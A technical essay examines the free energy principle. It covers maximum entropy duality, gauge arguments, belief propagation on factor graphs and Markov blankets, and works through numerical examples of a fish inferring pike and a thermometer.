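Sakthivadivel's paper already contains the fix in its general definition of constrained entropy, which sets each level to the process's actual average. If outside states follow the posterior once o is known, the levels are 1.194 for the first constraint and 0.500 for the second, and both propositions then give the posterior. He remarks that the Legendre transform could produce the result but is largely unnecessary. Unlike reversing the sign, however, the transform keeps track of c.

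He calls the duality between the free energy and the entropy of beliefs "a bit trivial". He gives more weight to a further step, in which he swaps outside and inside and maximises the entropy of the system's own states.

Replacing free energy with entropy is useful partly because probability theorists have proved little about free energy and a great deal about entropy, as Sakthivadivel explains in *Agent/Environment Symmetry and Entropy/Free Energy Duality (Bayesian Mechanics I)*, a blog post about the paper. He adds that anyone who accepts maximum entropy already accepts some simple form of the free energy principle.

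For beliefs, that is true in a weak sense. Anyone who maximises entropy with this J at the right level reaches the posterior, but so does anyone who applies Bayes' rule. A person can accept a rule for forming beliefs without accepting that cells or stones encode beliefs formed by that rule, and this second claim distinguishes the free energy principle from ordinary statistics.

### Whether the choice of constraint is a gauge freedom

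Ramstead and colleagues treat the constraint function as a gauge, which is the physicists' term for a part of a description that one can choose freely without changing anything measurable. For example, adding ten volts at every point of a circuit changes no current, because currents depend only on differences in voltage.

Their argument begins with the maximum entropy solution, p(x) = exp(−λJ(x)), in which they absorb the normalising constant into the multiplier. Taking logarithms gives the condition

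−ln p(x) − λJ(x) = 0.

Now add a new function J′(x) to the constraint and, at the same time, multiply p(x) by exp(−λJ′(x)). The condition becomes

−ln p(x) + λJ′(x) − λJ(x) − λJ′(x) = 0.

The two terms in J′ cancel, leaving the original condition. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the choice of constraint is arbitrary and does not affect the "action", their term for the constrained entropy being maximised. They call the choice that produces approximate Bayesian inference the Bayesian gauge.

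The algebra is correct, but the belief changes. Let J′ be 1.386 for a pike and 0 for no pike. Both states now have an energy of 2.303. The compensating factor cuts the pike's weight from 0.4 to 0.1, so the probability of a pike falls from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the condition holds before and after. If we keep the normalising constant explicit, the largest value of H[q] − E_q[J] also falls, from −0.693 to −1.609.

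Some changes to the constraint do behave like the ten volts and leave the belief unchanged. One is adding the same number to the level c and to J in every state. Another is doubling J and c while halving λ. Jaynes had already noted that describing a constraint differently should not alter the resulting distribution. Ramstead and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of his, but it does not keep the distribution the same, which is what made the original a redundancy.

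Anyone can check a probability of 0.8 by counting how often a pike turns up after a shadow. This makes p different from the gauge-dependent quantities in physics to which they could compare it, such as the phase of a quantum particle, because no experiment can reveal a particle's absolute phase.

They also argue that because choosing a prior is choosing a gauge, approximate Bayesian inference works for arbitrary priors. It works in the sense that one can always carry out the calculation, but the answer still depends on the prior, as it did for the fish with priors of 0.5 and 0.1. With enough evidence, two such fish would usually come to agree, though showing this requires a separate argument about accumulating data.

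The gauge argument does supply a rule for revising a belief when the constraint changes, which is to multiply the belief by exp(−λJ′) and normalise. Bayes' rule is an example. Before the shadow appears, the fish's two states, pike and no pike, each have an energy of 0.693. The shadow adds −ln 0.8 = 0.223 to the energy of a pike and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 to the energy of no pike, which gives the energies of 0.916 and 2.303 used throughout.

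Geometrically, states with the same value of J have the same probability, so if J(x, y) = x² + y², the states of equal probability form rings around the origin. Ramstead and colleagues identify the constant probability along each ring with parallel transport, which means carrying a quantity along a path without altering it. They use this to separate a system's motion along the rings from its motion across them, which may help describe how a physical system moves. The geometry illustrates the account of belief but adds no support beyond the derivation, because the updating rule and the rings both follow directly from p(x) = exp(−λJ(x)).

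### Whether the duality unites the two kinds of free energy

Gottwald and Braun accept that free energy from constraints, as in Jaynes's principle, and variational free energy can be converted into each other, but they hold that the two remain "inherently distinct" because of what a person knows at the start in each case.

In the die problem, the measured average determines the multiplier λ, and the exponential form of the answer comes from the method. Approximate inference instead starts from a positive function that needs normalising, such as the fish's 0.4 and 0.1, with no measured average to match and no multiplier to find.

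One can always write the positive function as exp(−βE), with an energy E and an inverse temperature β. Gottwald and Braun object that because this is always possible, it does not explain why such quantities should exist. The choice of E and β also isn't unique, since the fish's numbers correspond to energies of 0.916 and 2.303 with β = 1, and equally to energies of 0.458 and 1.151 with β = 2. Nothing about the fish or the pike makes one scale more correct than the other, whereas the number of spots on a die has a fixed scale.

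In *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, Balsubramani (2024) similarly observes that researchers usually apply statistical mechanics to energy-based models (machine-learning models defined by an energy function) by formal analogy, taking the energy as given and leaving out the observed averages behind it. In his own derivation, each constraint fixes the average of a chosen feature at its average over a data set.

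The duality removes the mathematical difference between the two kinds of free energy, but not this difference in justification. The posterior has the greatest entropy at its average energy however an agent arrives at it. The fish could compute it by division, or by minimising the KL divergence in the other direction, from the posterior to the belief, which has the same minimum but does not contain the belief's entropy. So if an animal's beliefs match the posterior, we can't conclude that it was trading energy against entropy.

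Evidence of a real trade-off would have to come from λ. In a constrained problem, λ can take any positive value and changes with the constraint, whereas exact inference fixes it at 1, and any other value means that the agent is overconfident or underconfident. If λ rose and fell with some limit that experimenters could measure separately, such as the time available for thinking, the constraint reading would explain something that the inference reading does not. Gottwald and Braun cite experiments that relate the amount of information processing to reaction and planning times, though these concern choices between better and worse options, where reward takes the place of energy.

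Even then, the meaning of λ depends on how one divides F between the constraint and the baseline. So far the baseline has been the uniform distribution, and the constraint has applied to the whole energy, including the prior. Gottwald and Braun point out that Bayes' rule also follows from constraining only the log-likelihood and staying as close as possible to the prior. The solution is then proportional to p(s) p(o|s)^λ. The table compares the two versions for the fish that assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to a pike. Each entry is the probability of a pike after the fish sees a shadow.

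| λ | Uniform baseline, constraint on the joint probability | Prior as baseline, constraint on the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.64 |

The two versions agree only at λ = 1. Doubling λ makes the fish less worried about pike in one version and more worried in the other. To estimate an animal's λ, an experimenter would first have to decide what counts as the constraint. Minimising F does not determine that choice, because F is the same in both versions.

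Kenny's derivation comes closest to uniting the two readings, because its constraint is something the agent does know in advance. He starts with the model's full joint distribution over observations and hidden states. For the original fish, this gives 0.4 to a pike with a shadow, 0.1 to a shadow without a pike, 0.1 to a pike in clear water and 0.4 to clear water without a pike. The constraint is the observed shadow, so the new distribution must give no probability to clear water. Among the distributions that satisfy this constraint, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the model keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between the two remaining cases, so it is the posterior. Its divergence from the model is 0.693, the minimum of F.

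Balsubramani traces the justification for choosing the distribution closest to the baseline back to a calculation Ludwig Boltzmann made in 1877. In n independent draws from the baseline distribution P, the probability of observing the frequencies Q is roughly exp(−n KL[Q ‖ P]). As n grows, almost every sample that satisfies the constraint has frequencies near those that satisfy it with the smallest divergence from P. This extends the counting argument for the die to outcomes that are not equally probable under the baseline.

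Kenny's version has no λ to adjust, and it doesn't need a value of c that depends on already knowing the posterior. But it also has no trade-off, and its baseline is the generative model instead of the uniform distribution. On this reading, the fish that minimises F changes its model only as much as the shadow requires, and its belief is only as uncommitted as the model allows.

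## Local constraints in a network of beliefs

So far the fish has had only two or three hidden states to consider. With many hidden variables, no agent can minimise F over all of them at once, because each new variable multiplies the number of joint states. If the fish tracks whether a pike is near at 60 successive moments, there are 2^60 (about 10^18) possible histories, and an unrestricted belief assigns a probability to each.

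But most large models consist of small pieces. Whether a pike is near now may depend on whether it was near a moment ago, but not on everything that happened before. Once the observations are fixed, the joint probability is a product of factors f_a(s_a), where s_a stands for the few hidden variables that factor a depends on. A factor graph is a drawing of this product. In *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms*, Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss (2004) draw a circle for each variable, a square for each factor, and a line between them wherever the factor depends on the variable.

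Suppose the fish sees a shadow at one moment and clear water at the next, and let s₁ and s₂ record whether a pike is near at each. The model has three factors:

- f₁(s₁) combines the prior with the shadow, and is 0.4 for a pike and 0.1 for no pike, as before.
- f₂(s₁, s₂) is 0.9 if the situation stays the same and 0.1 if it changes.
- f₃(s₂) is the probability of clear water, 0.2 with a pike and 0.8 without.

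The agent holds a local belief q_a for each factor and a local belief q_i for each variable, instead of a single belief over all the variables. These beliefs must satisfy two kinds of local constraint. Each belief must sum to one, and summing q_a over all its variables except s_i must give q_i. The beliefs for two factors that share a variable therefore have the same marginal for that variable.

### How the multipliers become messages

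The quantity to minimise is the Bethe free energy, named after the physicist Hans Bethe, who introduced the approximation in 1935:

F_B = Σ_a Σ q_a(s_a) ln [q_a(s_a)/f_a(s_a)] + Σ_i (d_i − 1) H(q_i),

where d_i is the number of factors that depend on s_i. The first part is the free energy of each piece, computed as if the piece were a model on its own. It subtracts the entropy of s_i once for every factor that contains s_i, and the second part adds back the excess.

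Yedidia and colleagues show that the stationary points of F_B, where small permitted changes to the beliefs leave F_B unchanged to first order, are the fixed points of an older algorithm called belief propagation. The steps are easiest to follow in *Variational Message Passing and Local Constraint Manipulation in Factor Graphs* (Şenöz, van de Laar and colleagues, 2021), which arranges the graph so that each variable belongs to exactly two factors.

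Agreement between beliefs is a constraint of the kind Jaynes used. For each state of a shared variable, let J be 1 in that state and 0 otherwise. The average of J under q_a is then the state's probability under q_a, and it must equal the level c. In the die problem c was a measured number, but here it is the state's probability under q_i, which has yet to be found. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the multipliers for factor a and variable s_i form a function, λ_ia(s_i).

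Setting the derivative with respect to q_a to zero gives

q_a(s_a) ∝ f_a(s_a) Π_i exp(λ_ia(s_i)),

where ∝ means "equal after normalising". This is the exponential form of the die solution again. Write m_ia(s_i) for exp(λ_ia(s_i)), and call it the message that factor a receives about s_i. If s_i belongs to factors a and b, the derivative with respect to q_i gives

q_i(s_i) ∝ m_ia(s_i) m_ib(s_i).

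The two beliefs must agree, so summing q_a over its other variables has to give q_i. The message m_ia appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

m_ib(s_i) ∝ Σ f_a(s_a) Π_{j≠i} m_ja(s_j),

where the sum runs over the variables of factor a other than s_i. This is the update rule of belief propagation. To find what factor b should receive about s_i, one multiplies factor a by the messages it has received about its other variables and sums those variables out.

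For the fish, the message from the first moment to the second is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37 for a pike and 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13 for no pike. Multiplying by the probabilities of clear water gives 0.074 and 0.104, so the fish believes with probability 0.416 that a pike is near now. The message from the second moment to the first is 0.26 for a pike and 0.74 for no pike. Multiplying by 0.4 and 0.1 gives a probability of 0.584 that a pike was near when the shadow passed, down from 0.8 before the water cleared.

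Both pairs of products add up to 0.178, which is p(o). The three factors contribute 0.814, −0.566 and 0.121 to the Bethe free energy, and the two variables contribute 0.679 each. The total is 1.726, which equals the surprisal, −ln 0.178. The fish has found the exact posterior without minimising over whole histories.

### Why the method is exact without loops

Belief propagation gives the exact posterior if the factor graph has no loops, because local beliefs that agree then fit together into a joint distribution. For a chain of three moments, that distribution is q(s₁, s₂) q(s₂, s₃)/q(s₂). Summing it over s₃ gives back q(s₁, s₂), and summing over s₁ gives back q(s₂, s₃). The joint distribution's variational free energy equals the Bethe free energy, so minimising one minimises the other. For 60 moments, the fish needs 59 tables of four numbers instead of about 10^18 probabilities.

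De Vries works through a loop-free model with seven variables of ten values each. Computing the belief about one variable directly means summing a million terms for each of its values. He estimates that message passing takes "a few hundred" operations, but three of his factors have 1,000 entries each, so a few thousand is more realistic. That is still far fewer than the direct method needs, and the difference grows with the size of the model.

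According to Yedidia and colleagues, researchers have independently invented this algorithm many times, including for decoding noisy transmissions and tracking moving objects. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, is the version for Gaussian beliefs in which messages travel only forwards in time. A fish that passed messages only forwards would have the correct belief about the present, 0.416, but would never revise its belief about the past from 0.8.

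### Three pike and two pools

When the graph has a loop, local beliefs can agree with one another even though no joint distribution matches all of them. Suppose three pike each live in one of two pools, and a fish is certain that the two pike in each pair are in different pools. For each pair, it gives probability 1/2 to each of the two arrangements that separate them, and for each single pike, it gives probability 1/2 to each pool. Every belief sums to one, and every pair belief agrees with the single-pike beliefs.

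No joint distribution has these pairwise beliefs, because two of any three pike must share a pool. The Bethe entropy, which is the entropy part of F_B with its sign reversed, doesn't show this contradiction clearly. Each pair has an entropy of ln 2, and each pike belongs to two pairs, so its own entropy of ln 2 is subtracted once, giving 3 ln 2 − 3 ln 2 = 0. A joint distribution with zero entropy would put each pike in a definite pool, but the fish is completely uncertain about each one. With a fourth pike and the same certainty about every pair, the Bethe entropy would be 6 ln 2 − 8 ln 2 = −1.386, and a distribution over discrete states can't have negative entropy.

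Belief propagation also fails on a model that contains no contradiction. Suppose each pike is in either pool with probability 0.5, independently of the others. For each pair, the fish observes a cue that has probability 0.9 if the two are apart and 0.1 if they are together. The exact posterior probability that any given pair is apart is 0.664. It can't exceed two thirds, since at most two of the three pairs can be apart at once. Belief propagation gives 0.9. Each pike on its own is equally likely to be in either pool, so the messages are all uniform, and the cues about the other two pairs don't affect the belief about a given pair.

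Şenöz and colleagues cite a proof that the Bethe free energy is convex when a graph has only one loop, which ensures that belief propagation converges. The pike graph has one loop, so convergence there isn't evidence that the answer is right. With more loops, the messages may also oscillate indefinitely. Still, Yedidia and colleagues report that belief propagation often gives surprisingly good results on graphs with loops. Its best-known success is in decoding, which uses such graphs.

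The loop also removes the guarantee that free energy is never below surprisal. For the three cues, the surprisal is 2.797 nats and the Bethe free energy is 2.079. If the cues became completely reliable, they could not all occur together, so the surprisal would be infinite, but the Bethe free energy would still be 2.079. An agent that compared models by their Bethe free energy would not notice that this model could not have produced its observations.

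Peltre (2023), in *Local Max-Entropy and Free Energy Principles, Belief Diffusions and their Singularities*, locates the error in the entropy. Average energy is a sum of terms that each depend on one piece, so local beliefs determine it exactly. Entropy depends on the whole joint distribution, and the Bethe formula omits a term that is zero when the network has no loops but generally nonzero when it does. Even if the fish held the exact pairwise beliefs, the Bethe entropy would be 1.915 nats, while the true entropy is 1.814.

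The remedy is to use larger pieces. Yedidia and colleagues let groups of variables exchange messages, and find that well-chosen groups can make the result far more accurate with little extra computation. In the example, a single piece containing all three pike would give the exact answer. But the table for a piece grows exponentially with its number of variables, and Yedidia and colleagues say that choosing the best groups is an open problem.

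### Fixing temperature or fixing average energy

Peltre asks whether the equivalence between minimising free energy and maximising entropy still holds in local form. His Problem A is to find local beliefs that agree with each other and make the local entropy stationary, given a fixed average energy. Problem B is to find beliefs that make the local free energy stationary at a fixed temperature, which means a fixed multiplier λ on energy. A third problem varies how the total energy is divided among the pieces, and its solutions correspond to those of Problem B.

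For a single belief over all the states, each of the first two problems has one solution, and the solutions are the same when λ and the average energy match. The local problems still correspond, in that any solution to B also solves A at its own average energy, but either may have more than one solution. Entropy is a concave function of a belief, so it has a single maximum. The local entropy adds the entropies of some beliefs and subtracts those of others, so it may not be concave.

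For example, suppose four minnows like to swim together. Each is equally likely to be in the left or the right pool, and for each of the six pairs the fish observes a cue that has probability 0.9 if the two minnows are together and 0.1 if they are apart. The cues carry no information about which pool the minnows are in. With λ = 1, belief propagation has three solutions that treat all the minnows alike.

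| | A given minnow is in the left pool | A given pair is together | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided solution | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.159 |
| Left-pool solution | 0.998 | 0.996 | 3.398 |
| Right-pool solution | 0.002 | 0.996 | 3.398 |
| Exact posterior | 0.5 | 0.997 | 2.706 |

None of the three solutions gives correct beliefs about both the pairs and the single minnows. The undecided solution is unstable. If all the messages tilt slightly towards one pool, the tilt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each round, and the fish ends up almost certain of that pool for no reason. The two one-sided solutions exist only if λ is greater than 0.5. Peltre finds the same pattern in his example, where two further solutions appear as the temperature falls.

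Fixing the average energy doesn't remove the ambiguity. If it is fixed at 4.72 nats, the undecided solution satisfies the constraint with λ = 1, and so does a one-sided solution with λ ≈ 0.59, in which each minnow has a probability of 0.91 of being in the favoured pool. The one-sided solution has the higher Bethe entropy, 0.93 nats against 0.56. A fish that maximised local entropy would therefore prefer a one-sided belief without evidence for it, which is what Jaynes designed his principle to prevent. So the maximum entropy reading of free energy minimisation does not fully hold in a network with loops.

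Peltre compares the coexisting solutions to supercooling, in which a liquid persists below its freezing point. He also shows that a small change in the model can make a solution unstable, after which the beliefs jump to a different one. To find solutions more reliably, he treats belief propagation as a continuous flow that the usual algorithm follows in steps of size 1. Smaller steps leave the set of solutions unchanged, and in tests on a 50 by 50 lattice, halving the step size made the algorithm converge much more often.

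Peltre suggests that the local problem may be more realistic than the global one for brains, because neurons interact locally and it is unclear what a single probability distribution over everything would describe. If so, the errors above would be predictions about animals rather than defects in an approximation. However, he offers message passing as a metaphor for how neurons behave and does not test it.

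### Further constraints and the algorithms they produce

Even on a graph without loops, the sums in the update rule may have no simple solution. Şenöz and colleagues show that adding or relaxing local constraints on the beliefs produces many of the standard inference algorithms.

| Local constraint | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring beliefs agree fully on shared variables | Belief propagation |
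| Variables within a piece are independent, singly or in groups | Variational message passing |
| A Gaussian approximation at the belief's peak replaces the factor | Laplace propagation |
| Neighbouring beliefs agree only on chosen averages | Expectation propagation |
| One variable has a single value, which the algorithm adjusts | Expectation maximisation |

Assuming independence makes the calculation easier because the messages then use averages of ln f_a instead of sums over f_a itself. If the fish treats s₁ and s₂ as independent, its best belief gives a pike a probability of 0.662 at the first moment and 0.338 at the second, compared with the exact 0.584 and 0.416. The error is larger for the probability that the situation stayed the same, which the fish puts at 0.447 instead of 0.809. The assumption raises its free energy by 0.39 nats, from 1.726 to 2.117.

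A designer can confine such an assumption to the part of the model that needs it. In one example, Şenöz and colleagues track a moving point from 100 noisy observations. Belief propagation is exact when they know how much random variation the motion contains. If that amount is unknown, they assume it is independent of the point's positions, but keep the dependence between successive positions and use ordinary messages everywhere else.

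Expectation propagation is closest to Jaynes's original problem because two neighbouring beliefs need to agree only on the averages of a few chosen functions, such as those that determine the mean and variance. The message is the exponential of a weighted sum of these functions, with a separate multiplier as the weight for each. Belief propagation is the special case in which the functions are detailed enough to force full agreement.

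Researchers in neuroscience often combine the Gaussian approximation with independence, partly because they consider the computations plausible for neurons. Bogacz's example organism, which estimates the size of food, uses an even simpler belief, a single point. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* combines several restrictions in a model with four variables. One variable takes its observed value, a second has a single value that the algorithm optimises, and the other two keep a joint belief.

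Observation is also a local constraint, as it was in Kenny's derivation. Şenöz and colleagues clamp a variable by requiring the belief about it to put all the probability on the observed value, which also stops messages from passing through the variable. If the fish saw directly whether a pike was near at one moment in a long chain, learning more about earlier moments would not change its belief about later ones.

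De Vries treats restrictions on the form of a belief as constraints in the same sense as observations. He uses this to argue that minimising F under constraints is a principle of reasoning in its own right, and that Bayes' rule is the special case in which the only constraints are data. His argument relies on axioms that Shore and Johnson published in 1980. These require, among other things, that an update give a unique answer and that information about one subject leave beliefs about unrelated subjects unchanged.

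The algorithm treats clamped variables and the independence assumption alike, but they have different justifications. A clamped variable records something the agent has learned. The independence assumption contradicts the agent's own model, in which successive moments are strongly related, and the agent adopts it only to save computation. Jaynes's case against unsupported regularities gives no reason to assume an independence that the information rules out. The uniqueness requirement also fails for the four minnows. Minimising F under computational restrictions may still be good engineering, but these axioms don't show that it is the correct way to reason.

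### Agents with limited time and power

De Vries proposes building robots and other physical agents around local constraints. In his design, which he calls reactive message passing, each factor recomputes its messages only when the messages it receives change. A new sensor reading first affects only the nearby part of the graph, and a missing reading does not stop the rest from updating. RxInfer, an open-source toolbox, implements the method. The user specifies a model and a set of constraints, and the software passes the messages. Planning can use the same operations on a model of the future.

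The designer, or the agent itself, can then match the constraints to its resources. A drone tracking ten targets has roughly a tenth of its computing power for each, and less as its battery runs down. It could assume independence where computing power is short and keep more detailed beliefs elsewhere. When a deadline arrives, it acts on the beliefs it has. In the fish example, stopping before the second observation was passed back would mean acting on a belief of 0.8 about the earlier moment instead of 0.584.

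De Vries expects performance to decline gradually under such limits, since each local update is designed to lower the Bethe free energy. However, Şenöz and colleagues warn that when the network has loops, the Bethe free energy may oscillate from one round to the next, so an agent that stops early could stop while the free energy is high. De Vries's paper contains no benchmark comparisons with other methods, so how often this would matter in a working robot is still unknown.

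The proposal does give the constraints a source outside the mathematics. If shortages of time or power determine which dependencies an agent ignores, an experimenter should be able to predict the pattern of its errors. For instance, a hurried fish should be worse at judging how long pike tend to stay than at judging whether one is near.

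## From a physical boundary to inference about the outside

The fish and the other agents so far had a generative model and a belief because someone built them in. Friston and his colleagues claim that we can describe any physical system that lasts and has a suitable boundary as holding a belief about its surroundings, even if nobody built one in. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) derives this for systems whose long-run statistics are Gaussian.

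A thermometer has all the parts the derivation requires. The one in this example is in a closed box and is so small that molecular collisions make its reading jitter. Let s be the air temperature, b the glass temperature and μ the height of the liquid column, each measured as a difference from its long-run average. The units are degrees for s, two degrees for b and centimetres for μ.

### Random motion with unchanging statistics

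The derivation starts from an equation for the thermometer and its surroundings together:

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

Here x lists all the states, and the flow f(x) is the part of the change that depends on the present state. Noise alone would spread the states without limit. If the flow pulls them back strongly enough, the two effects balance, and the probability of each state stops changing. The resulting distribution is the steady-state density, p(x). For example, suppose the air temperature obeyed ds/dt = −s + noise, where the noise alone would add 2 to its variance per unit of time. The temperature would keep fluctuating, but its variance would settle at 1.

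Suppose the temperature of the thermometer's glass has a variance of 1 in the steady state. When the glass is at b, the expected air temperature is 2b, with variance 1, and the expected height of the column is 0.5b, with variance 0.25. Given the units, the air is on average as warm as the glass, and the column rises half a centimetre for every two degrees.

Da Costa and colleagues use the steady-state density as the generative model, with the air temperature as the hidden state and the glass and the column as the observation. This density describes how often the states actually occur, so the model can't be wrong about the world in the way the fish's prior could be.

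### The Markov blanket condition

The air is the external state, the glass is the boundary state and the column is the internal state. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

p(s, μ | b) = p(s | b) p(μ | b).

Someone who knows the temperature of the glass then learns nothing more about the air by looking at the column. The thermometer meets this condition if, at any given glass temperature, the jitter of the column is unrelated to the remaining variation in the air. Its surprisal is then

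−ln p(s, b, μ) = ½[b² + (s − 2b)² + 4(μ − 0.5b)²] + constant.

Multiplying out the squares gives products of b with s and of b with μ, but no product of s with μ. For Gaussian densities, the absence of that product is equivalent to the blanket condition.

For agents that act, researchers divide the boundary further into sensory and active states. Sensory states respond to the outside and affect the inside, but the inside does not affect them directly. Active states respond to the inside and affect the outside, but the outside does not affect them directly. Da Costa and colleagues give the example of a bacillus, whose membrane supplies the sensory states and whose actin filaments supply the active ones. The boundary need not be a surface in space, as long as it separates the variables in this way.

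### A flow that climbs and a flow that circulates

Once a system has a steady-state density, its flow splits into two parts:

f(x) = Γ∇ln p(x) + Q∇ln p(x).

The gradient ∇ln p points in the direction where log-probability rises fastest. Γ is half the covariance of the noise, and Q is an antisymmetric matrix, so swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. If either matrix varies with the state, the formula needs a correction term.

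The first part moves the system towards more probable states, while the noise scatters it away from them. The second part is at right angles to the gradient, so it carries the system around the contours of equal probability. For example, if two variables have a round Gaussian density centred on zero, then at the point (1, 0) the first part points back towards the centre and the second points straight up or down. In a film run backwards, the motion towards more probable states would look statistically the same, but the circulation would reverse. Ramstead and colleagues consider circulation a useful model of biological rhythms.

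If the thermometer has no circulation and each variable receives independent noise with Γ = 1, the formula gives

ds/dt = 2b − s + noise,

db/dt = 2s + 2μ − 6b + noise,

dμ/dt = 2b − 4μ + noise.

The air relaxes towards the temperature of the glass, and the column relaxes towards the height that matches that temperature. The air and the column don't appear in each other's equations. The glass and the air influence each other, and each enters the other's equation with a coefficient of 2.

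### When the two kinds of boundary come apart

In this thermometer, the air and the column affect each other only through the glass, and they are statistically independent given the state of the glass. Adding circulation between the air and the column does not change the steady-state density, so the glass is still a Markov blanket. But with a circulation of strength 1, the column's equation becomes dμ/dt = s − 4μ + noise, so the column responds directly to the air and not at all to the glass. Da Costa and colleagues give a similar example and acknowledge that a Markov blanket does not rule out direct influence between inside and outside.

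Conversely, two things with no direct contact can remain correlated even when the state of the boundary between them is known. In a thermometer that doesn't disturb what it measures, the air affects the glass and the glass affects the column, with no effects in the other direction. Yet at a given glass temperature, the correlation between the air and the column is about −0.04. This is because the column's height also depends on earlier glass temperatures. If the column is high for the present temperature of the glass, the glass was probably warmer a moment ago and has been cooling, which suggests cool air.

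| Thermometer | Change in the air | Change in the column | Do air and column affect each other directly? | Is the glass a Markov blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 2b − s | 2b − 4μ | No | Yes |
| With circulation | 4b − s − 4μ | s − 4μ | Yes | Yes |
| One-way | −s | b − μ | No | No |

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) use two four-variable systems to prove that neither kind of boundary implies the other. Papers on the principle had called both "Markov blankets".

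Some of those papers assume both that the flow respects the boundary and that no circulation crosses it. Biehl and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, the sensory states can't directly affect the inside. Without circulation between two groups of states, either each directly affects the other or neither does, and the inside by definition doesn't directly affect the sensory states. The four groups then form a chain from outside to sensory to active to inside, so an animal's eyes could affect its brain only through its muscles.

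In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examine how often the conditions hold in weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that can have a cycle of perception and action. They find that Markov blankets and the required limits on circulation occur together only in a very narrow range of cases. Those cases need a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things, because an animal and its environment rarely affect each other in matching ways. Aguilera and colleagues expect stronger coupling and nonlinear interactions to make a blanket even harder to find.

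### How common Markov blankets are

Ramstead and colleagues, including Beren Millidge, an author of that critique, reply that the systems in it are too small. They appeal to the sparse coupling conjecture, which holds that a sufficiently large random system has a Markov blanket if most of its variables affect only a few others. They report a proof of a weaker version, which uses a "blanket index" to measure how far a system departs from the exact condition. The probability that this index is zero tends to one as the number of variables grows. A teaspoon of water has about 10²³ molecules, so most physical systems are large in the relevant sense.

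The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of complexity. Aguilera and colleagues expect trouble from strong and nonlinear interactions, while the conjecture relies on many variables with few connections. The one-way thermometer gives some support to the reply, because its departure from a blanket is slight even with three variables. But a result about typical random systems may not apply to organisms, which natural selection has made far from random. Two variables in a large, sparse system may also be nearly independent simply because they are far apart, and then the inside carries little information about the outside. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a thesis by Da Costa, describes the existing demonstrations of the conjecture as partial.

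The thesis also redefines the boundary of a thing as a Markov blanket over paths, which means that the histories of inside and outside must be independent given the history of the boundary. This solves the problem of the one-way thermometer. Given the whole history of the glass temperature, the column depends only on its own noise, so it has no further dependence on the air.

However, the reciprocal thermometer fails the new test. Its glass responds to both the air and the column, so the history of the glass gives information about their sum. Once that history is known, knowing one also gives information about the other. Dividing the boundary into sensory and active states avoids this if the two groups receive independent noise, because no boundary variable then responds directly to both sides.

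Testing for a blanket in a real organism would require recordings of its inside, its boundary and its surroundings. Da Costa and colleagues suggest checking whether inside and outside are independent given the boundary, and then whether expected internal states correspond to expected external ones. They call this an outstanding challenge. Measurement error alone could make the first check fail. If an experimenter measured the glass temperature of the reciprocal thermometer with an error variance of 1, equal to the variance of the glass temperature, the air and the column would still have a correlation of 0.47 given the measured value. The experimenter would probably conclude, wrongly, that the glass was not a blanket.

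This sensitivity is also relevant to whether a blanket is a feature of a model or of the world. The term comes from Bayesian networks, where a Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model that makes another variable independent of the rest. The condition therefore applies to a distribution over variables that someone chose to include. A cell's membrane exists whichever variables a biologist records, but it counts as a Markov blanket only for some choices of variables.

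The principle starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and applies to whatever meets it. Ramstead and colleagues say that it is not a claim about what things really are. Limiting the principle to things that meet the definition answers the objection that some systems lack blankets, but it weakens the claim that the principle covers everything that persists, since a system can persist without meeting the definition.

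### From boundary states to a belief

When the glass is at b = 1, the expected air temperature is 2 and the expected height of the column is 0.5. At b = 2, they are 4 and 1. The expected air temperature is always four times the expected height, since 2b = 4 × 0.5b. This rule links the inside to the outside, and Da Costa and colleagues call it the synchronisation map, σ. Here σ(μ) = 4μ. For the thermometer, the map is the scale a maker could print on the glass, at four degrees per centimetre.

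Such a map does not always exist. Suppose the boundary has two variables, and the expected external state is 2b₁ + b₂ while the expected internal state is 0.5b₁. The boundary states (1, 0) and (1, 3) both give an expected internal state of 0.5, but the expected external states are 2 and 5, so the expected internal state doesn't determine the external one. Da Costa and colleagues prove that the map exists exactly when any two boundary states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. Ramstead and colleagues require that no two boundary states share an expected internal state, which is stricter than necessary. For example, many patterns of light on the retina can produce the same activity in the visual cortex, and the map can still exist if those patterns come from the same scene.

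With the map in place, Da Costa and colleagues assign a belief to every internal state. A column at height μ encodes a Gaussian belief about the air, with mean 4μ and variance 1. The posterior, p(s | b), is Gaussian with mean 2b and the same variance. The free energy is the divergence between them plus the surprisal of the glass and column:

F(b, μ) = 8(μ − 0.5b)² + 2(μ − 0.5b)² + b²/2 + 1.145.

The first term is the divergence and the rest is the surprisal. With the glass at b = 1, a column at 0.5 encodes the correct mean of 2 degrees, and F is 1.645. A column at 0.75 encodes a mean of 3 degrees, which adds 0.5 nats of divergence and 0.125 nats of surprisal, so F rises to 2.270.

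The approximate Bayesian inference lemma generalises this result. If a system has a steady state and a synchronisation map, its internal state encodes the best available belief about the outside exactly when it is the expected internal state given the boundary. This belief is the posterior when the density is Gaussian. For other densities, Da Costa and colleagues propose a Gaussian approximation around a peak, which makes the inference approximate.

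The lemma is correct for the thermometer, but largely by construction. The map and the variance of the belief both come from the steady-state density, so an expected internal state could hardly encode anything except the right answer. Entropy plays no part in selecting the belief, because every column height encodes a belief with the same variance and therefore the same entropy, 1.419 nats. Minimising F then amounts to minimising average energy, as it did for Bogacz's food-seeking organism. The maximum entropy description is more informative when applied to the thermometer's own states.

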